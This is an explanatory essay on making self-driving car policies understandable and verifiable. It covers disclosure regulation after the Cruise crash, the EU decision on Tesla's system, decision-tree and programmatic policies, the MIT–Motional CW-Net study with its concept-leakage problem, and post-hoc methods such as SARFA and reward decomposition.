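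No explanation method would have prevented this failure, because Cruise's staff already knew what the car had done. Cruise would have controlled even a perfectly faithful explanation of the manoeuvre, just as it controlled the video. Finding the cause did help with repairs, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to collisions. But the regulators needed prompt access to the recordings and a truthful account from the company.

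Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses that problem more directly. It makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, and it provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. Gardner (2026), a lawyer writing for the firm Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to shape Britain's technical requirements and the Act to add authorisation, operator licences and supervision during use. Much of this, including what manufacturers must record and share, still depends on secondary legislation.

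### Europe's decision on Tesla

Tesla's supervised system raises a different disclosure problem because the driver remains responsible for everything it does. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October, after Germany's transport ministry objected to "Full Self-Driving". The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved it in April after 18 months of testing. Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* traces the approval to UN Regulation No. 171 and Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law. Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance and requires a camera to monitor the driver. Article 39 allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer describes the safety implications and provides test results showing at least equivalent protection, but it doesn't require the car to explain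 its manoeuvres to the driver.

A committee of member states may vote on 15 December on whether to extend the approval across the EU. To pass, the extension needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the 12 countries already allowing the system have 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%, which is below both thresholds. Germany supports approval. TechCentral.ie reports that France won't authorise the system as it stands, although Tesla Mag found no public French position on the vote. Rejection would invalidate the existing national approvals, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026).

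Much of the dispute concerns speeding, which anyone can observe and regulators can negotiate limits on without an explanation of the neural network. Drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and Sweden's transport administration wanted Tesla to remove the feature. After talks with Germany, Tesla capped the excess at 10%. A Brussels pedestrian group found that the system broke the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested.

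Tesla's overall safety claim is harder to check. The company reports 4.1 times fewer accidents than in manual driving, over 100 million kilometres in five countries. Clubic notes that no independent body has audited this figure. The figure also leaves out every mistake a driver corrected in time to avoid an accident. French engineers are now testing two cars themselves instead of relying only on Tesla's data, so they can measure how often the system needs correction.

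### Judging behaviour and asking for reasons

An authority can reasonably decide whether to approve a system mainly by judging its behaviour. A track test works equally well on a written rule and an end-to-end network, and a manufacturer can't pass it just by giving a plausible explanation. A law requiring a reason for every manoeuvre would probably produce many messages like "Slowing for a crosswalk". An authority would have to remove the crosswalk and see if the car still slowed to find out whether such a message was true, so it would need behavioural tests anyway.

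Rare faults are harder for this approach. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs describes indicators that could reveal danger before crashes accumulate. Researchers tried them on data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time (chance is 50%). Such indicators could catch a car that follows too closely. But the policy that ignores hidden crosswalks can pass the van at full speed on an empty road without producing a near miss, so the indicators would show nothing wrong until someone steps out.

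After a self-driving car hits someone, the authority has to decide whether to recall the fleet, keep it off certain streets or leave it running. That decision depends on what would make the car fail again, which the crash alone doesn't show. This is the best argument for a legal duty to explain a single decision, and the duty could be quite narrow. The manufacturer would reproduce the event from the recorded data, change one part of the scene at a time, and show which change made the car brake. After Cruise, the authority would be unwise to accept those results without being able to repeat the runs itself. Both the manufacturer and the authority would need a working copy of the software that was driving at the time, because an update may have changed the policy since the crash.

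## Policies simple enough to read

An authority would need fewer reruns if it could read the policy. With an interpretable policy, people read the same rule that drives the car, so premise 2, faithfulness, holds automatically. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 54 works that train readable policies directly and 34 that fit a readable policy to an opaque one. Decision trees are the most common form, used in 27 of the 88 works.

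A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. An invented one for the street with the van might look like this:

```
Is a person in the car's path?
  yes: stop
  no:  Does a parked vehicle hide a crosswalk less than 30 m ahead?
         yes: Is the speed above 20 km/h?
                yes: slow
                no:  keep speed
         no:  keep speed
```

The tree has seven nodes: three tests and four leaves, which hold the actions. If the second test checked whether the car ahead is braking, an engineer would notice the brake-light shortcut on first reading.

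### Copying a neural policy into a tree

Finding a good tree is much harder than reading one. *SPOT* (2025), which proposes a way to optimise tree policies, calls the problem notoriously difficult. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid part of the difficulty by training a neural network first. Their algorithm, VIPER, then copies it:

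1. Train a neural policy by RL, and keep its action values.
2. Let the neural policy drive, and record each state with the action it chose.
3. Weight each recorded state by the gap between its best and worst action value.
4. Draw a training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
5. Let the tree drive. Label the states it reaches with the actions the neural policy would have chosen there, and add them to the records.
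6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, and keep the best tree.

Step 5 deals with distribution shift, which happens because the tree's errors take it to states that the network never visited. In a lane-keeping simulation in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022), trees that learned only from a network's driving scored −359, even with 256 leaves, while trees that also learned from their own mistakes scored 395 with 16 leaves.

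The weight in step 3 is

w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In the van state, slowing has a value of 1.5 and stopping has a value of −2, so the weight is 1.5 − (−2) = 3.5. On an empty straight, where the actions differ by only 0.2, the weight is 0.2. The van state is therefore 17.5 times as likely to enter the training set. A small tree can't match the network everywhere, so the weights make it match where a mistake could have serious consequences. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a tree trained without the weights needed 7,967.

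The weights are reliable only if the network's value estimates are. A network that has learned the brake-light shortcut may assign similar values to all the actions at a hidden crosswalk on an empty road, and VIPER would then give that state almost no weight.

Some policies also fit badly into a tree. The distance at which a car should slow grows with its speed, but a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate that relationship with a series of tests. Adding "seconds until the crosswalk" as an input would replace them with one test. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that a tree that approximates the expert poorly also performs poorly. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored 4% less than the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off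 between size and performance.

### Policies written as programs

Programs can also use memory, such as a sensor's last few readings. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that could drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They first wrote a sketch, a grammar that restricts the search to programs of a certain shape. Their sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering tool. A PID controller corrects the gap between a reading and its target, using the gap's current size, recent total and rate of change.

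A trained network guided the search. The algorithm fitted candidate programs to the network's actions, ran the best candidate for a lap, and checked what the network would have done in the situations that came up. Without that last step, or without the sketch, the search ran for twelve hours without finding a program that could finish the race.

The resulting accelerator program uses two of the car's 29 sensors. In simplified notation:

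```
target = 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, otherwise 0.40
acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − latest engine speed)
```

The accelerator policy holds the engine near a fixed speed, slightly higher in the exact middle of the track. A reader can see that it does not use information about the bends ahead, which would be hard to establish for a neural network.

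The program lapped 13% slower than the network on the easier training track and 45% slower on the harder one, but it steered more smoothly and handled failing sensors far better. It also finished all four tracks it had not trained on, while the network crashed on every one.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs handled new tracks because they drove slowly. They halved the reward for speed and trained new networks. On the easier track, 13 of 30 networks learned to finish, and most of those also finished each of the two unseen tracks. On the harder track, only 4 of 15 learned to finish, but all four completed both unseen tracks and lapped the training track faster than the program did. In a grid-world test, small networks that received only the information the programs used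 also transferred to much larger grids in four of five tasks. The programs' success on new tracks therefore probably came more from cautious driving than from being readable, although many of the networks trained with the lower speed reward never learned to finish their training track.

*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) points out that writing a suitable grammar takes expertise and limits what the program can express. It instead has a language model write the control program and a numerical method tune the constants. *Code to Control* (2026) takes a similar approach, and its tests include Atari games. It found that a revision can make a good program worse, so the method has to keep the best version so far.

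### Trees that learn by small adjustments

RL usually improves a policy through many small adjustments, but a small adjustment to a tree often changes nothing. When the hidden crosswalk is 28 metres away, moving the tree's threshold from 30 to 31 metres leaves the action the same, so training can't tell whether the change was an improvement. A differentiable decision tree solves this by turning each test into a probability. For the crosswalk test it could be

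y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(30 − d)))

where d is the distance in metres and α sets how sharply the answer switches from no to yes. With α at 0.5 and d at 28, y is 0.73. If the "yes" branch brakes at 2 m/s² and the "no" branch doesn't brake, the car brakes at 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 m/s². Moving the threshold to 31 raises that to 1.64, and training can now register whether braking slightly harder earned more reward.

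Such a tree is hard to read, because every branch contributes to every action and each test may combine all the inputs. Earlier methods hardened the tree after training, keeping one input per test and rounding each probability to yes or no. In the example, this would change the braking from 1.46 to 2 m/s². In the lane-keeping simulation of Paleja and colleagues, hardening lowered the average score from 464.7 to −43,526.

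Paleja and colleagues use hard tests throughout training and calculate the adjustments as if the tests were soft. The tree that learns is then the same tree that drives. Each leaf holds a short formula, such as an acceleration that depends on two inputs. They compared these trees with copied trees and with neural networks of three sizes (higher scores are better):

| Simulated task | Tree trained by RL, two inputs per leaf | Tree copied from a network | Best of three networks |
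|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a curving lane | 458.5 | 395.2 | 478.2 |
| Smoothing traffic on a one-lane ring | 121.9 | 121.5 | 121.8 |
| Smoothing traffic on a multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 | 1,249.4 | 1,239.5 |
| Smoothing traffic on a figure-of-eight road | 1,088.6 | 1,113.8 | 1,104.3 |

Paleja and colleagues trained readable trees that roughly matched neural networks on the traffic tasks. They report an improvement of up to 33%, but that figure compares their best tree on the multi-lane ring with the average of the three networks. Compared with the best network, the gain is about 3%.

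Lane keeping shows more of a trade-off between performance and readability. With a fixed action in each leaf, the tree scored 374.2. Replacing the fixed action with a formula that uses one input raised the score to 437.6, and using two inputs raised it to 458.5. With all twelve inputs the tree scored 476.6, almost as good as the best network, but its sixteen twelve-input formulas are not easy to read.

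*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, adds simulated roads with the lane layouts of two American interstates. In the same paper, 34 people rated the trees easier to follow than neural networks, though such ratings don't show that anyone would oversee the car better. *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2026) describes work on extending interpretable RL to simulated highway traffic in which one driver has learned to behave irrationally. City streets with hidden pedestrians would be a much harder test than any of these.

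### Proving properties and editing the policy

Engineers can prove that a readable policy has a property for every possible input, whereas simulated runs only sample the inputs. Suppose the manufacturer claims that above 20 km/h the car never keeps its speed when a parked vehicle hides a crosswalk less than 30 metres ahead. The van tree has two leaves at which the car keeps its speed. The car reaches one only at 20 km/h or less, and the other only when no vehicle hides a crosswalk less than 30 metres ahead. The car can reach neither leaf under the claim's conditions, so the claim is true.

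If the second test asks about brake lights instead, the proof fails and produces a counterexample: a hidden crosswalk with no other car braking.

A computer can check larger trees. Paleja and colleagues explain that the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. They give the example of checking that a car never accelerates beyond a set limit when a person is within five metres. For neural networks, the time can grow extremely fast with size. Bastani and colleagues tested a tree and a neural network in five Pong situations, measuring how far the inputs could change before the policy changed its action. Each check of the tree took under 3 seconds. For the network, a leading verification tool of the time took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the situations and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

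Bastani and colleagues also built a simplified Pong game and extracted a 31-node tree that played it perfectly in testing. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. They used this case to find the part of the tree that chose badly, and added one node at the top to override it. They ran the check again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. An engineer could similarly fix the brake-light tree by adding a test for hidden crosswalks, without retraining a network, which might change its behaviour elsewhere.

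A proof about outcomes needs an exact model of the world. The simplified Pong game has one. For balancing a pole on a cart, Bastani and colleagues approximated the physics and checked only the first ten time steps. Nobody has equations for what pedestrians will do, so one can prove that a car slows for a reported hidden crosswalk, but not that it never hits anyone. Some provable properties are also useless. Verma and colleagues proved that their program's acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but acknowledged that the simulator limits commands to a fixed range anyway.

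### Whether a copied tree explains the network

The neural network that the simplified Pong tree imitates did not have the fault that the solver found in the tree. The proof that the repaired tree never loses therefore applies only to the tree, and the network may have other faults. Saulières classifies both VIPER's trees and Verma's programs as surrogate models, readable imitations of an opaque policy. But Bastani and colleagues intended the tree to replace the network as the controller. Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations doesn't apply to a tree used this way, because the tree is then the policy. If the network stays in control, the tree is only an explanation and is wrong wherever the two differ.

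Suppose the network slows for brake lights, and in the simulator another car brakes almost every time a van hides a crosswalk. A tree that tests for the hidden crosswalk would then match the network about as well as one that tests for brake lights. If the algorithm chooses the crosswalk test, the tree will slow at a hidden crosswalk even when no other car is there, while the network would drive past. This tree would be safer than the network if it replaced it, but an engineer who used it to explain the network would wrongly conclude that the network slows for hidden crosswalks.

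### Large trees and opaque inputs

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves. Bastani and colleagues limited the depth of their Pong trees to 16, so an engineer could trace any single decision by answering at most 16 questions. To find out when the tree moves the paddle up, the engineer would have to combine every path that ends in "up", probably more than a hundred. A driver might learn the seven-node van tree before a trip, but not the 385 rules of the larger tree. A solver can search all of those paths, so a tree can be easy to verify even when it is too large to understand as a whole.

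*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes ways to cut branches from copied trees and uses smaller size as one sign of readability. Size is an imperfect guide, because few people could predict a lap from the accelerator program, even though it is a few lines long. Rajabpour and colleagues illustrate a program for leaving a tight parking space that anyone could act out: drive forward to the left until the car in front is too close, reverse to the right, continue until there is room to pass, then straighten up.

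A policy's safety depends on its inputs as much as its rules. In a real car, a neural network would probably detect whether a parked vehicle hides a crosswalk. The proof about the van tree shows that the car slows if the network detects the hidden crosswalk, but not that the network will detect it. In the Cruise crash, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so a readable rule to pull over after a side impact would still have made the car pull over.

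Readable rules still make such faults easier to locate. When a car fails to slow for a crosswalk, engineers can check its log. If the crosswalk is missing from the log, they know to improve detection, and if it is listed, the rule is wrong. Cercola and colleagues had to train a separate classifier to make the same distinction for Alpamayo.

But a tree can respond only to the inputs on its list. A human driver who sees a ball roll out from behind the van will expect a child to follow, while the van tree has no input for balls. The driving simulations of Verma and Paleja supplied quantities such as speed and position directly, so their results don't show how much worse a car would perform if it had to reduce camera images to a short list. The concept-wrapper network is one attempt at a compromise.

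## Planning through named concepts: a test on a real car

The concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, uses a neural network to interpret the scene, but makes its final choice of path depend on a short list of named concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist". Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues). *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026.

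CW-Net is a concept bottleneck model. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes such models as having to make predictions using concepts people can understand, usually ones that experts chose in advance. If the concepts are named accurately, anyone who reads them can see what the last step of the decision depended on.

### Replacing the planner's last layer

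Motional's planner doesn't work directly from camera images. A separate perception system turns the sensor data into a description of the scene, s, which lists the road users and adds the map and the route. The planner then works in four steps:

1. A generator proposes several candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
2. Two encoder networks combine the scene with each path and summarise the result as a list of numbers, zᵢ.
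3. A reward layer, R, turns each list into one number, rᵢ = R(zᵢ), which is higher the more the path resembles human driving.
4. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

The company trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving, using inverse reinforcement learning. The numbers in zᵢ have no names, so an engineer can see which path the planner chose but not why.

CW-Net removes R and puts two new layers in its place:

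cᵢ = C(zᵢ)

r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

C is a classifier that gives each concept a score, which the dashboard shows as a percentage. R′ calculates the reward from those scores alone. The car again follows the path with the highest reward.

In an invented example, there are two candidate paths near the van, and R′ multiplies the three scores by −2, −3 and −4 and adds the results.

| Candidate path | Close to another vehicle | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Reward |
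|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 40% | 70% | 1% | −2.94 |
| Slow | 40% | 20% | 1% | −1.44 |

The planner chooses slowing by a margin of 1.5, which comes entirely from "Approaching stopped vehicle" because the other two scores are the same for both paths. But the dashboard shows the chosen path's scores, where "Close to another vehicle" is twice as high as "Approaching stopped vehicle". A driver who took the largest percentage as the reason for slowing would be wrong. To show the reason, the display would have to compare the chosen path with the runner-up.

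Kenny and colleagues trained C and R′ together and froze the rest of the network. C had to match labels that give the type of each recorded scene. R′ had to prefer the path that the original planner chose, with a penalty of

loss = −log [exp(r′*) / Σ exp(r′ⱼ)]

where r′* is the new reward for the original planner's choice and the sum covers all the candidates. If the original planner slowed near the van, the loss in the example is 0.20. If it kept its speed, the loss is 1.70, and training adjusts both layers to make that choice more likely. CW-Net therefore copies the planner's mistakes along with its skills, which is what an engineer looking for those mistakes would want.

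CW-Net grew out of the prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net), an earlier design for making deep RL interpretable. PW-Net compares the current situation with specific example scenes, called prototypes. Near the van, a prototype might be a recorded scene in which the driver slowed beside a parked truck. CW-Net instead uses general types of scene, which Kenny and colleagues consider more robust, but its explanations are less detailed. The display can show that the car is stopping because the scene resembles those labelled "Approaching stopped vehicle", but not what makes them similar.

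### Driving scores and concept accuracy

The team compared the planner with and without CW-Net in closed-loop simulations on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. They report differences of less than 1% on every measure, but two of the error measures in their results differ by 1.1% to 1.3%, in CW-Net's favour. The original planner was competitive with the leading entries in a nuPlan contest, although it did slightly worse when starting from a standstill.

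Motional's account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, is a little more flattering than the preprint. In it, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, describes the result as a difference of less than 1% from top driving algorithms. In the preprint, the figure compares the planner with and without the concepts, so it shows that adding them barely reduced its performance.

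The concepts were much less accurate. On recordings the team had kept out of training, C had a mean accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% (the share of its detections that were correct) and a recall of 77% (the share of real instances it detected). For a concept with these average figures, C would correctly detect 77 of every 100 scenes that involve it and falsely detect it in about 258 others.

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* is more favourable, reporting that training on 130 million labelled examples made the concepts accurate in a wide range of settings. But *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a report on the *Nature* version in the newsletter The Rundown, notes that the supplementary results still show classification errors.

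The display can be wrong about the road and still faithfully explain the car's decision. If the car brakes because C wrongly detects a stopped vehicle on an empty road, the display shows the real reason for a bad decision. An engineer needs that information, but a driver who reads the display as a description of the road would be misled.

### Three cases on the test track

The team then ran CW-Net on a real car, on a closed course or a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with an engineer and a researcher on board. Tomov says the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. Those gaps made surprising behaviour easier to find, but the rarer failures of a mature planner might not fit a short list of concepts as well.

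The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed that the zone was the cause. The display showed a high score for "Close to another vehicle", suggesting that the cars parked nearby were the cause. When the driver manually moved the car away from them, the score fell and the car set off.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because moving the car changed its position relative to everything around it, not just the parked cars. The test also used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts ran in parallel with the planner's decision and did not affect the choice of path, so the display was an after-the-fact explanation. That explanation may well have been right, but Tomov's statement that the concepts directly determine the car's behaviour doesn't apply to this variant.

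At another spot the car always stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place. Kenny and colleagues aligned the runs in time and measured the distance between them, which was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Across all the tests, the car also tended to slow down when this score rose above 50%.

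Removing the cone showed that the driver was wrong, but it didn't show that the concept made the car brake, because the team changed the road, not the concept itself. With CW-Net, an engineer could test this more directly by replaying the scene in software, holding "Approaching stopped vehicle" at zero for every candidate path, and checking whether R′ now picks a path on which the car keeps going. That would be the same kind of intervention as switching on the dashboard brake light by hand.

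The driver drove manually toward a cyclist, then switched on the automation at a speed that felt safe. The car stopped every time, but the score for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Over time the driver noticed the low score and began to switch on the automation at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a rule-based backup system had overridden it.

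The driver was right to be more careful, but the low score alone couldn't show why. The planner could also have taken the cyclist into account without C reporting it, since C misses 23% of real instances on average. Someone had to examine the planner's inputs to find out. Elsewhere in the preprint, Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, but more recordings wouldn't help because the planner receives no information about cyclists.

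The low score prompted caution, and investigators found the cause afterwards, as The Rundown reports. MIT News is less accurate in saying that the explanations revealed the faulty configuration.

This case also shows that a driver can understand the planner better yet predict the car's behavior less accurately. The driver at first mistakenly thought that the planner was stopping for the cyclist, but still correctly expected the car to stop. A driver who concluded from the low score that the car wouldn't stop would have understood the planner better but made the wrong prediction. Knowing that the planner isn't stopping for the cyclist becomes valuable when the backup system fails or has too little room to stop. To help drivers both understand the planner and predict the car, the display would have to show that the backup system was braking.

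### How much of the decision the concepts explain

Kenny and colleagues call these explanations causally faithful because R′ receives only the concept scores. In the main version of CW-Net, the scores affect the choice of path, which is an advantage over a separate program that writes a message afterwards. But this doesn't guarantee that the names attached to the scores are correct.

This problem is usually called leakage. A concept score is a number with many decimal places, so it can carry information unrelated to its label. Suppose the planner near the van responds to brake lights, but the list has no concept for them. Training still pushes C and R′ to copy the planner's choices. C might learn to raise the score for "Close to another vehicle" on any path where the car keeps its speed while the car ahead is braking, and R′ would then reject those paths. The car would slow for brake lights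 without the dashboard showing that they were the reason. An engineer who looked up the rejected path would read that it came too close to another vehicle, even though distance had played no part in the rejection.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures of leakage. Concepts-task leakage is information about the final decision beyond what accurate concept labels would provide. Interconcept leakage is information about one concept contained in the score of another. In the brake-light example, concepts-task leakage would be high because the score for "Close to another vehicle" helps predict the planner's choice for a reason unrelated to closeness.

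CW-Net looks particularly exposed to leakage because it has to choose between paths using concepts that were labelled only by scene. All the candidate paths near the van share the same scene's labels. If C reproduced those labels perfectly, every path would get the same scores and the same reward, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. The planner must therefore rely on differences in the scores that the labels don't determine. Some of these differences may be sensible, such as a higher score on "Approaching stopped vehicle" for a path that heads straight for a stopped van than for one that slows early. But scene labels can't confirm that the classifier learned this and not something else.

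The results give some reason for suspicion, because concepts with a precision of 23% were enough to reproduce the original planner's driving almost exactly. The preprint also reports a "ranker accuracy" of 0.94 to 0.95 without defining it. If this is the share of scenes in which CW-Net picks the same path as the original planner, the scores contain far more information about the right path than the accuracy of their labels would suggest. This evidence is indirect, but an engineer could test the suspicion by rounding every score to yes or no. If the planner then made very different choices, the exact percentages contained information that the names alone don't convey.

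Even without leakage, the concepts would account for only part of what the car does. A sudden stop can begin in several places:

| Where the stop begins | What happens | What the concept display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The system reports a car that isn't there | Probably a high score, but not where the error began |
| Path generator | Every candidate path brakes | Scores that made no difference to the stop |
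| Encoders and classifier | The network treats an empty road like a familiar scene with a stopped vehicle | A high score, but not why the scenes seemed alike |
| New reward layer | It ranks a braking path highest | The scores behind the chosen path, but not those of its rivals |
| Backup system | It overrules the planner | Nothing about the backup system |

Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth braking case from their analysis because the path generator had caused it. CW-Net is therefore most useful to someone who knows, or can find out, that the planner's ranking of paths caused the manoeuvre. An engineer can check this in the car's logs, but a driver watching the dashboard usually can't.

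### What people learned from the display

Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 participants to find out whether other people would draw the same conclusions as the safety driver. They recreated the three track cases and told participants what the driver had first believed. One group saw the CW-Net explanation, while the other saw a generic explanation so that both groups had a similar amount to read. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief.

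Average agreement was 3.37 in the group with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 in the other group. The gap is about 1.6 times the typical spread of the ratings, which is very large for a study of this kind, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The result shows that people noticed the explanation and understood that it conflicted with the driver's belief. It is weaker evidence that they understood the car, since someone can stop blaming the cone without knowing what the planner will do on the next street. The generic explanation gave the control group no reason to doubt the driver, and a false message such as "Slowing for a pedestrian" might have reduced belief in the cone just as effectively. The researchers also chose cases in which the driver had been wrong, so the study couldn't show how often the display would lead people to abandon a correct belief. With so many false reports,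 that could happen quite often.

The later studies come closer to testing whether people can predict what the car will do. According to The Rundown, the *Nature* version includes an online study of nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. A separate study of situational awareness, with 99 participants analysed, compared the concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. This is a tougher comparison than a generic message, because speed and steering also help people anticipate a manoeuvre. The researchers reported that the concepts improved predictions, including during surprising events. MIT News describes a significant improvement in studies based on real driving in Las Vegas, but neither account gives the size of the improvement.

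A person was driving when the team recorded the public-road drives for the 99-person study, so the planner's choices never moved the car, as in an open-loop test. The study can show that concepts help people anticipate what happens in a recorded drive, but not how well people would anticipate a car driving itself.

These studies measured beliefs and predictions. They provide decent evidence that people can understand an explanation (premise 3) and some evidence that it helps them predict the car (premise 4). The preprint goes further, saying that better anticipation ultimately results in safer driving. MIT News says only that a driver who knew about the cyclist fault could slow down or take control sooner. The Rundown points out that no one has demonstrated fewer crashes or timely intervention.

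The driver's lower speeds in the cyclist tests are the only reported change in how someone used the car. They came from one driver on repeated runs, without matching runs with the display off. Some of the extra caution may have come from practice or from knowing what the researchers were studying. The driver also had time to think between runs.

A driver in traffic has much less time to read the scores than an engineer replaying the drive, who can pause at any moment and study every one. The Rundown reports that the researchers' project page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. The page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a production display must avoid distracting them.

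## Explaining an opaque policy after the fact

Engineers have to replace part of the planner to use CW-Net. Many after-the-fact methods leave the neural network unchanged, while a few record extra information during training. Depending on the method, these methods explain which inputs mattered, which goals the car traded off, what would have led to a different action, or what the policy tends to do over many trips.

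Suppose first that the policy near the van actually responds to the hidden crosswalk. Without the van, the crosswalk would be visibly empty, so all the safety values would be 0 and the totals would change.

| Action | Value with the van | Value without the van |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −1 | 5 |
| Slow | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop | −2 | −2 |

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that mattered most to a decision. A common way to make one is to change one part of the input at a time, for example by blurring a patch of the camera image, and measure how much the policy's output changes.

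The result depends heavily on which output the program measures. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows a chess position in which earlier methods marked White's queen as important to a bishop move that did not involve the queen. Removing a queen changes the value of every move, and those methods couldn't separate that general effect from a specific effect on the bishop move.

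Their own method, SARFA, first converts the action values into shares that add up to 1:

P(slow) = exp(Q(slow)) / Σ exp(Q(a))

Slowing has a share of 0.90 with the van and 0.08 without it, so the difference, Δp, is 0.82. An input that raised all three values equally, such as a shorter distance to the destination, would leave the shares unchanged and have a Δp of 0.

SARFA then checks whether the change also rearranged the other actions. Between keeping speed and stopping, keeping speed has a share of 0.73 with the van and 0.999 without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is 0.31 here. The final score combines both results:

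K = 1 / (1 + D) = 0.77

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp) = 0.79

This average, the harmonic mean, is low if either quantity is low. If a policy responds only to brake lights, removing the van would change nothing, so the van would score 0, while the brake lights would score highly. An engineer could discover the shortcut this way.

One of the earlier methods scores an input by how much the chosen action's value falls when the input is removed. The van's score is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, because slowing is also a little safer without the van. The score is negative even though the van is the reason the car slows.

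SARFA has a similar weakness with hazards. Suppose the crosswalk were more dangerous, and keeping speed had a safety value of −15 instead of −6. The car would have a stronger reason to slow, yet the van's SARFA score would fall from 0.79 to 0.20. A hazard matters because it makes some other action worse, but SARFA treats effects on other actions as a sign of irrelevance. Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on chess, Go and Atari games, and its maps helped chess players solve puzzles, but this flaw could be serious in driving.

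### Reward decomposition and forecasts

Reward decomposition shows which goals counted towards an action. Engineers give the network a separate output for each part of the reward, and the policy chooses the action with the highest total. For example, a car might slow down because slowing scores 5 points higher than keeping speed on safety, 2 lower on progress and 0.5 lower on comfort, a net advantage of 2.5.

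With ten or more reward parts, this comparison could be hard to take in. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) shortens it by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of slowing add up to 2.5, and the safety advantage alone outweighs them. If someone asks instead why the car slowed rather than stopped, the answer is progress alone, because slowing gains 4 in progress and 0.5 in comfort but loses 1 in safety.

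The parts must all be calculated for the same future driving. Suppose that after slowing, the car can either pass the crosswalk (progress 4, safety −2) or wait (0 for both). Passing has the higher total, so the value of slowing should include 4 for progress and −2 for safety. An earlier algorithm, HRA, calculates each part as if the car will next take the action that is best for that part alone. It therefore combines the 4 for progress from passing with the 0 for safety from waiting, and gets a total of 4 instead of 2. In a small grid game, this error left HRA's player pushing against a wall beside the treasure. Taking the treasure would end the game, whereas HRA calculated the value of staying as if the player could still collect some gold and then come back for the treasure.

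Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the action with the highest total:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

Here c is one part of the reward and a⁺ is the best next action overall. They proved that this converges to the correct values when the program stores a separate number for every state and action. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, but in the grid game the networks' values came very close to the exact ones.

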